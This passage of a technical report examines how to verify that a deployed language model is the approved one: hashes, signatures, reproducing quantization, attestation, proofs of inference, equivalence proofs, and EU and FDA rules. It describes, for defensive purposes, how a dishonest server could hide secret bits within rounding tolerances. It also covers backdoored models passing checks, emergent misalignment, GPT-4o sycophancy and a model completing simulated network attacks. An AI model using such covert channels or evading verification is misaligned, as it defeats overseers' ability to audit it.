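| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | from 4 September 2025 | at least 30 |
| Unlikely tokens in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Compiler bug in Claude's token selection | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September 2025, depending on the model | 9 to 18 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
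| Claude Code: earlier reasoning cleared | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code: instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

These cases cannot show how often tests miss a change, because companies publish accounts like these only after someone has noticed a problem. A change that made answers slightly worse for a few people might never lead to an investigation, so the incidents above are probably unusually large or visible.

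Outsiders also have to take the companies' word for these explanations, since only the companies have the server logs and training records. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code from that model as a precaution. It also said that it never lowers quality because of demand, which outsiders cannot confirm from Claude's answers alone. xAI blamed rogue employees for two unauthorized changes to the system prompt of its Grok model on X in 2025, and a bad update for a third.

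### Testing one checkpoint and releasing another

Even a thorough evaluation before release applies only to the version that the evaluators received. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which tested an Anthropic model. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. It could not complete a second simulation, called Cooling Tower.

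AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this checkpoint completed the first attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI concludes that later versions of a model can meaningfully change estimates of what it can do.

The results for the first attack do not establish that the newer checkpoint was better. If both versions had the same chance of success, a difference at least as large as 3 versus 6 successes in 10 attempts would occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, a tester would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The success on Cooling Tower adds some evidence of improvement, but if the earlier version also had ten attempts there, a difference at least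 as large as 0 versus 3 successes would still occur by chance about 21% of the time.

The uncertainty matters beyond AISI because Anthropic had also given the newer version to partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The April results were for an earlier set of weights with the same name as the partners' version.

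## What each way of verifying a deployed model proves

To rely on AISI's April results, Anthropic's partners would need to know which version of Claude Mythos Preview they were running. The *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summary, published by the research organization FAR.AI, says it is feasible to prove this with current methods. Such proof would let an auditor see whether a third party's evaluation still applies.

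Someone checking a deployed model may want to establish any of three claims:

- **Identity:** this file is the approved one.
- **Execution:** this file is producing the answers.
- **Acceptability:** the model has changed, but it still deserves approval.

### Is this the approved file?

The easiest check is to compare hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated hash. Two different files have about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of sharing a hash by accident, and nobody knows a practical way to construct such a pair. If the hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical.

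Any edit to a model's weights changes their hash, whether or not it affects the model's behaviour. Deleting Llama-7B's super weight ruins the model and swapping two neurons leaves its function the same, but both change the hash. A mismatch therefore doesn't show whether the edit matters. A matching hash shows that the weights are the approved ones, but not that the approval was sound. If the approved model contained an undetectable backdoor, every faithful copy contains it too. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the system prompt or the serving code.

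A digital signature also identifies the publisher, who signs the file's hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. But people who run models on their own machines typically use a quantized copy, often made by someone else. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a signature on the original weights does not show which quantized copy to trust. The copy's maker can sign it, but a dishonest maker can also sign a tampered copy.

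The remedy is to repeat the quantization and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantized files, and could assess 198. None of them recorded everything needed to reproduce the file. This was partly inevitable, because GGUF has no field for the compiler and processor settings used to build the quantizer. These settings can cause tiny rounding differences, which can change the step size the quantizer picks when it searches for the smallest error.

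The files can sometimes be reproduced. In a trial with four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any files of the most popular 4-bit type from the published information alone. After supplying two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%.

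Accepting near matches instead would leave room for tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that harmless differences between builds could hide random changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights, which is 16 million weights in a model with 8 billion. A targeted edit to the token embedding table evaded their statistical tests. Exact reproduction rules out such changes, but it shows only that the deployed model is an honest quantization of the original. It would not expose an original designed to misbehave after honest quantization.

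*Hardware attestation* links the file to a machine. A chip computes a hash of the program it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. If that program also hashes the weights before using them, a remote checker gets evidence of both the file and the code that runs it. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents related tools as a way to protect model weights and users' data. The checker must trust the manufacturer, and anyone who extracts the key can sign false reports. The signed report covers only what the chip measured, so a system prompt that arrives later could change the model's answers without changing the report.

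### Reordering neurons to destroy hidden data

An owner can also use changes that don't affect a model's behaviour as a defence, because they still change the file. Attackers have hidden malware in the weights of shared models, for example in the last few bits of each number, where it barely affects accuracy. A separate program later reads the bits back in order. *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) disrupts this by randomly shuffling the neurons in each layer, which puts the hidden bits out of order but leaves the model's function the same, apart from rounding.

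Randomly shuffling a layer of n neurons leaves any given neuron in place with probability 1/n, so in a layer of 1,024 neurons, only about one stays where it was on average. Shuffling matters most against MaleficNet, a method that stores its data with enough redundancy to survive noise, fine-tuning and pruning. Gilkarov and Dubin report that shuffling defeats it.

The shuffling method moved 60% of the weights in Llama-3.2-1B and between 76% and 100% of those in four image networks. The defence fails if an attacker's hidden data fit in the weights that don't move. The proof also assumes that the attacker's program reads fixed positions, so it doesn't cover a program that first works out the original order. Shuffling doesn't change the function the network computes, so a backdoor triggered by special inputs still works. The owner should check the publisher's hash before shuffling, because it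 won't match afterwards.

### Is this file producing the answers?

A checker who has the weights can rerun a sample of requests and compare the results. Honest servers also differ in their arithmetic, so it is hard to decide how close the results must be. *DiFR* (2025) has the server and the checker use the same random seed, which leaves few valid choices for each token. With 300 tokens of output, its score was higher for a 4-bit copy than for an honest server more than 99.9% of the time. *IMMACULATE* (2026) compares logits instead, and treats 8-bit weights as cheating if the provider promised 16-bit ones.

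A tolerance for rounding differences also gives a dishonest server some freedom. Cooper and colleagues found that switching GPUs typically moved a margin by about 0.06 in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose a checker accepts either of two tokens whose logits are within 0.06 of each other, and that the density of margins near zero is 0.1. About 0.6% of positions qualify, or 12 in an answer of 2,000 tokens. If the server chooses freely at each one, about 2¹² = 4,096 different answers will pass, so it can hide 12 bits of a secret message in each answer, or 1.5 megabytes over a million answers.

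*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) lists other changes that could go undetected within a tolerance, including modified serving software and extra computations added to a batch. It also shows that a checker can often do without a tolerance. With enough information about the original setup, software can reproduce the rounding of several types of NVIDIA GPU bit for bit on different hardware. This works only if the server's routines add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on timing. The rounding errors are then evidence of which software and hardware the server used.

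Rerunning whole answers takes a lot of computation, so some methods check only part of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to all its intermediate values, then reveals those along one path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds. zkLLM, an older system that proves the entire computation, took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it. However, a partial check can miss a change. If only 1% of paths would reveal the change, a checker needs about 300 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

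### Proofs that don't reveal the weights

A provider that keeps its weights secret can't let outsiders rerun the model, but it can publish a *commitment*, a short code that ties the provider to specific weights without revealing them, and attach a proof to each answer. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the checker learns that the committed model gave the answer and nothing else about the weights.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a server claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B. The checker picks a list of random numbers r and tests whether

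Cr = A(Br)

This check only requires multiplying matrices by vectors. If one entry of C is wrong, the check detects the error unless the random number multiplying that entry is zero. With arithmetic modulo a prime near 2 billion, the chance of that is about 1 in 2 billion. Practical systems use related tests that cover every layer and don't require the checker to hold the matrices.

In arithmetic modulo a prime, numbers that differ by a multiple of the prime are equivalent, so a dishonest prover could replace one with another. Modulo 7, for example, 3 and 10 are the same. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore keeps every intermediate value below the prime. Sums in a language model can come close to that limit. Adding 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can give a total near 2²⁹, and the prime is about 2³¹.

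In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic developed with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It works on a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. The table compares FlashProve with Sable, which proves answers from models with public weights.

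| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active | 32 billion weights, all active |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | about 110 tokens per second | about 44 tokens per second |
| Extra computation | 72 to 94 times ordinary serving | 41 to 50 times its own integer engine |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
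| Time to check | 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |

The two overheads are not directly comparable because their baselines differ. FlashProve's baseline is the GPU time needed to run the same model in vLLM, a widely used inference engine, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Both systems are still far faster than earlier ones. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), a system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds.

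A provider would not have to prove every answer, because a checker could demand proofs for a random sample after receiving the answers. If the provider secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, checking 300 random answers would give a 95% chance of catching it. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so 300 proofs would cost about $19.

### The model in the proof is a different model

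Both systems prove the output of an integer version of the model, because floating-point results depend on the order of the arithmetic operations. The integer version is an edited model, so its outputs can differ from the original's. Sable's integer copy of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. For two newer Qwen models, the integer copies scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two benchmarks, though many individual answers may differ.

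A provider can't keep its ordinary server and add proofs later. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the top token of FlashProve's integer model at every position. This is unsurprising, since Solberg reports that FlashProve's model disagrees with a 16-bit one 6.8% or 9.4% of the time, depending on the text. Even at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match at every position less than 0.1% of the time, assuming positions are independent.

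The proofs also differ in how much of a reply they cover. By default, FlashProve proves one token. Another setting checks every token, but against a looser standard than always choosing the top token. Sable proves every token, along with the random choices and the point where the reply stops. Solberg developed the rival system, and so has an interest in the comparison.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, claims to produce proofs for ordinary floating-point servers without modifying them. This would remove the main obstacle, but the paper is a preprint by one independent researcher. Its main proof took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights, and Song has not finished part of the argument that the proof reveals no private information.

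Trusting a valid proof also requires trusting the program that checks it. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but Help Net Security notes that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. A FlashProve proof shows which model answered, so if the committed model has a backdoor, its backdoored answers will also have valid proofs.

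### Is the changed model still acceptable?

After a deliberate edit, the owner needs evidence about the new model's behaviour. The strongest would be a proof that the old and new networks agree on every input that matters. Teuber, Kern and Janzen (2025), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, developed a tool called VeryDiff that can prove three kinds of agreement:

- The outputs never differ by more than a chosen ε.
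- The top answer is always the same.
- The top answer is the same whenever the old network is at least δ confident in it.

VeryDiff tracks a range for the difference between the two networks as well as for each network's values. Suppose one network computes 2x and the other 2.01x, for x between −1 and 1. From the output ranges alone, −2 to 2 and −2.01 to 2.01, we could conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 4.01. Tracking the difference gives 0.01x, which never exceeds 0.01 in size. VeryDiff's ranges also record how each value depends on the input, but they lose precision at every ReLU. Tracking the difference limits that loss.

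The confidence rule becomes a simple condition on the logits. If the old network gives its top answer a probability of at least δ, every other answer has at most 1 − δ. The top logit z₁ must then lead every other logit zⱼ by

z₁ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ))

The lead is about 2.2 for δ = 0.9 and about 4.6 for δ = 0.99. VeryDiff searches for an input where the old network has this lead but the new one ranks another answer first. The proof succeeds if VeryDiff rules out all such inputs in a region.

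In one set of tests on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, VeryDiff proved that outputs stayed within ε in 150 cases and found a counterexample in 153. Standard networks for this task have six hidden layers of 50 neurons, or about 13,000 weights. On pruned networks that classify particle collisions, VeryDiff proved agreement above a confidence threshold in 77 cases, compared with 18 for a leading general-purpose verifier. Such a proof can guarantee very little if the threshold is high. For three of those networks, it held only where the old network was at least 99.99999% confident.

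Larger networks are a problem for any such method. Teuber and colleagues prove that deciding whether two ReLU networks always give the same top answer is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Reusing parts of a proof about the original network may help. *MUC-G4* (2025) found that such parts often remained valid after quantization, but less reliably after pruning.

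### Proofs for a whole range of weights

An owner may want a guarantee before knowing exactly what the edit will be. Zubair, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ModelStar*, fix the input and let the weights vary within a range. If the activations entering a layer are h₁, h₂ and so on, and each weight can move by up to ε, each of the layer's outputs can move by at most

ε Σ|hᵢ|

If each weight can change by up to ε = 0.01, the weighted sum of a neuron with input activations of 3 and 4 can change by up to 0.07. ModelStar computes the exact set of outputs the altered layer can produce, then carries a slightly enlarged set through the later layers. If no output in the final set gives a wrong label the highest score, every network in the range classifies the input correctly.

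Zubair and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits with about 1.6 million weights. They used ModelStar to prove that 189 of 200 images would keep the right label when every weight in the first layer could move by up to 0.03% of the layer's range (its largest weight minus its smallest). An earlier method could prove this for only 52. The largest network they tested was VGG19, an image classifier. When the weights in its first fully connected layer could move by up to 0.01%, the proof succeeded for 15 of 20 images. At 1%, each image took two hours on average.

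These results are far from covering 4-bit rounding, even for the small digit classifier, although the tool's documentation, VeriVITAL's *Weight Perturbation Verification (ModelStar)*, suggests that they already cover quantization. With N bits and one step size per layer, rounding moves a weight by up to 1/2ᴺ⁺¹ of the range, which is 0.2% for 8 bits and 3.1% for 4 bits. The tests on the classifier's first layer stopped at 0.05%, which corresponds to about 10 bits, and only the later layers were tested at the 8-bit level. Most tests also altered one layer at a time, while quantization usually alters them all.

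For language models, that leaves testing. Because a small test can easily miss a real loss, the owner can reverse the burden of proof by choosing the largest acceptable loss in accuracy, d, and requiring the results to rule out anything worse. If a share f of answers flips and the edit has no true effect on accuracy, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level is about

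n = 6.2 f / d²

With a flip rate of 5%, a limit of one percentage point requires about 3,100 questions, and a limit of 0.1 points requires about 310,000.

| Claim | Method | Access needed | What it proves | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Hash | file and approved hash | the file is the same, bit for bit | flaws in the approved model; changes to prompts or code |
| Identity | Signature | file and publisher's public key | the key's holder signed this file | a bad file with a valid signature |
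| Identity | Repeating the quantization | original weights and every setting | the copy is an honest rounding of the original | an original designed to misbehave after rounding |
| Identity and execution | Hardware attestation | signed report from the chip | the chip loaded the measured program and files | stolen keys; anything not measured |
| Execution | Recomputing samples | weights, prompts and seeds | the sampled answers match within a tolerance | other answers; choices inside the tolerance |
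| Execution | Zero-knowledge proof | commitment and proof | the committed integer model gave this output | flaws in that model; bugs in the checking program |
| Acceptability | Equivalence proof | both sets of weights | the networks agree across a region of inputs | inputs outside the region; rounding in use |
| Acceptability | Weight-range proof | weights and chosen inputs | those inputs keep their labels after any edit in the range | other inputs; larger edits |
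| Acceptability | Repeated testing | ability to query the model | losses on similar inputs are probably below a limit | rare inputs and secret triggers |

### One model through three changes

Suppose a hospital approves an open language model with 8 billion weights for summarizing patients' notes. It records the file's hash and the test results. Its engineers then round the weights to four bits, fine-tune the model on a few thousand of the hospital's own summaries and move it to a new type of GPU.

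Quantization changes the model file, so the original hash and signature no longer match. If the engineers recorded every setting, an auditor can repeat the rounding and confirm that the new file comes from the approved one. This doesn't show that the original test results still hold, since rounding can change many answers and even bring back unlearned text. No available proof of equivalence covers a model this large, so the hospital needs to repeat its tests on the 4-bit copy, including any that checked for removed material.

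The engineers fine-tune the model with LoRA, which can leave the 4-bit file unchanged and store the changes in a small second file. The hash of the 4-bit file still matches but no longer identifies the deployed model, so an auditor who checks only that file will approve a model that nobody is using. The hospital needs hashes of both files and of the instructions for combining them.

The auditor can also check that the fine-tuning happened as described. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) recomputes blocks of training steps and compares the resulting weights within a tolerance, because rounding errors build up over longer blocks. Cryptographic proofs of training are under development. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the measured part of the proof for a 512-token challenge took from 16 seconds for a model with 125 million weights to 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights took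 another 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, or about half an hour for the largest model.

Either method could show that the engineers used the agreed data, but not that the data had harmless effects. Betley and colleagues changed how a model answered unrelated questions with only 6,000 examples of insecure code. The hospital should therefore repeat tests on topics that the summaries don't cover, using the same system prompt as its staff will. If it monitors the model with a probe trained on the original model's activations, it should also retest the probe.

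**New hardware.** If the hospital moves the model to a new server, both hashes still match because neither file has changed. The old chip's attestation doesn't apply to the new chip, which must sign its own report. Test scores will probably be similar, but the text of many answers will differ, so the hospital should look only for differences beyond each machine's normal variation. An auditor who recorded enough about the old server may be able to reproduce its answers exactly using Cankaya's method. A zero-knowledge proof would be unaffected only if the hospital had been serving an integer version of the model from the start, since integer arithmetic gives the same result on any GPU.

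### When the law requires a new review

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines which changes to an AI system already on the market are a *substantial modification*. A change qualifies if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk uses or alters its intended purpose. Once those rules apply, a high-risk system will need a new assessment after such a change. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count.

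The European Commission uses a different test for general-purpose models such as large language models. Under its guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties for the modification if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the company can't find out that figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others.

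The hospital would be far below this limit. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so for a model of fixed size the comparison depends on the number of tokens. If the original was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the limit is 5 trillion. A data set the size of Betley and colleagues', with six thousand examples of 500 tokens each, comes to 3 million tokens, about 1.7 million times less than the limit. Quantization and new hardware involve no training. However, the threshold decides who carries a provider's legal duties and was not designed to test whether a model's behaviour has changed.

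The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get changes approved in advance. Congress authorized these *predetermined change control plans* in December 2022, and the FDA completed its guidance for AI-enabled software two years later. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, which require a new review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

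### Size, computation or effect

The size of an edit is the easiest trigger to verify, because anyone with both weight files can measure it without choosing tests or trusting the developer's account. But measures of size can conflict, and none of them predicts harm well, as super weights and neuron reordering show. A trigger based on size would also have missed the 2025 serving faults at Anthropic, which didn't involve an edit to the weights.

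A developer knows how much computation an edit will use before finishing it, and can usually document the amount. The amount is also a reasonable warning of new abilities, since a company that uses a third as much computation as the original training is probably trying to add some. But it is a very poor guide to small changes, since producing emergent misalignment and making Morris and colleagues' 13-number edit both took far less computation than that.

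Measured effect is closest to what a regulator cares about, and both the AI Act's definition and the FDA's plans rely on it in some form. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the tests and may leave out an important one. OpenAI, for example, had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o. A developer who picks the tests after making the edit can also choose ones that the edited model passes. The FDA addresses this by having the tests and pass marks fixed before the edit, but if the plan omits an important test, the same mistake will pass every time.

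For most edits, the measured effect is the better basis for deciding whether a full review is needed. Something still has to trigger the measurement, and a changed hash works well because even harmless edits change it. If the hashes cover the weights, prompts and serving code, and the record includes the hardware, any change can trigger a fixed set of tests, with a full review if the model fails. A computation threshold is still useful for long training runs, because a model that has gained new abilities may pass every test written for the old one.
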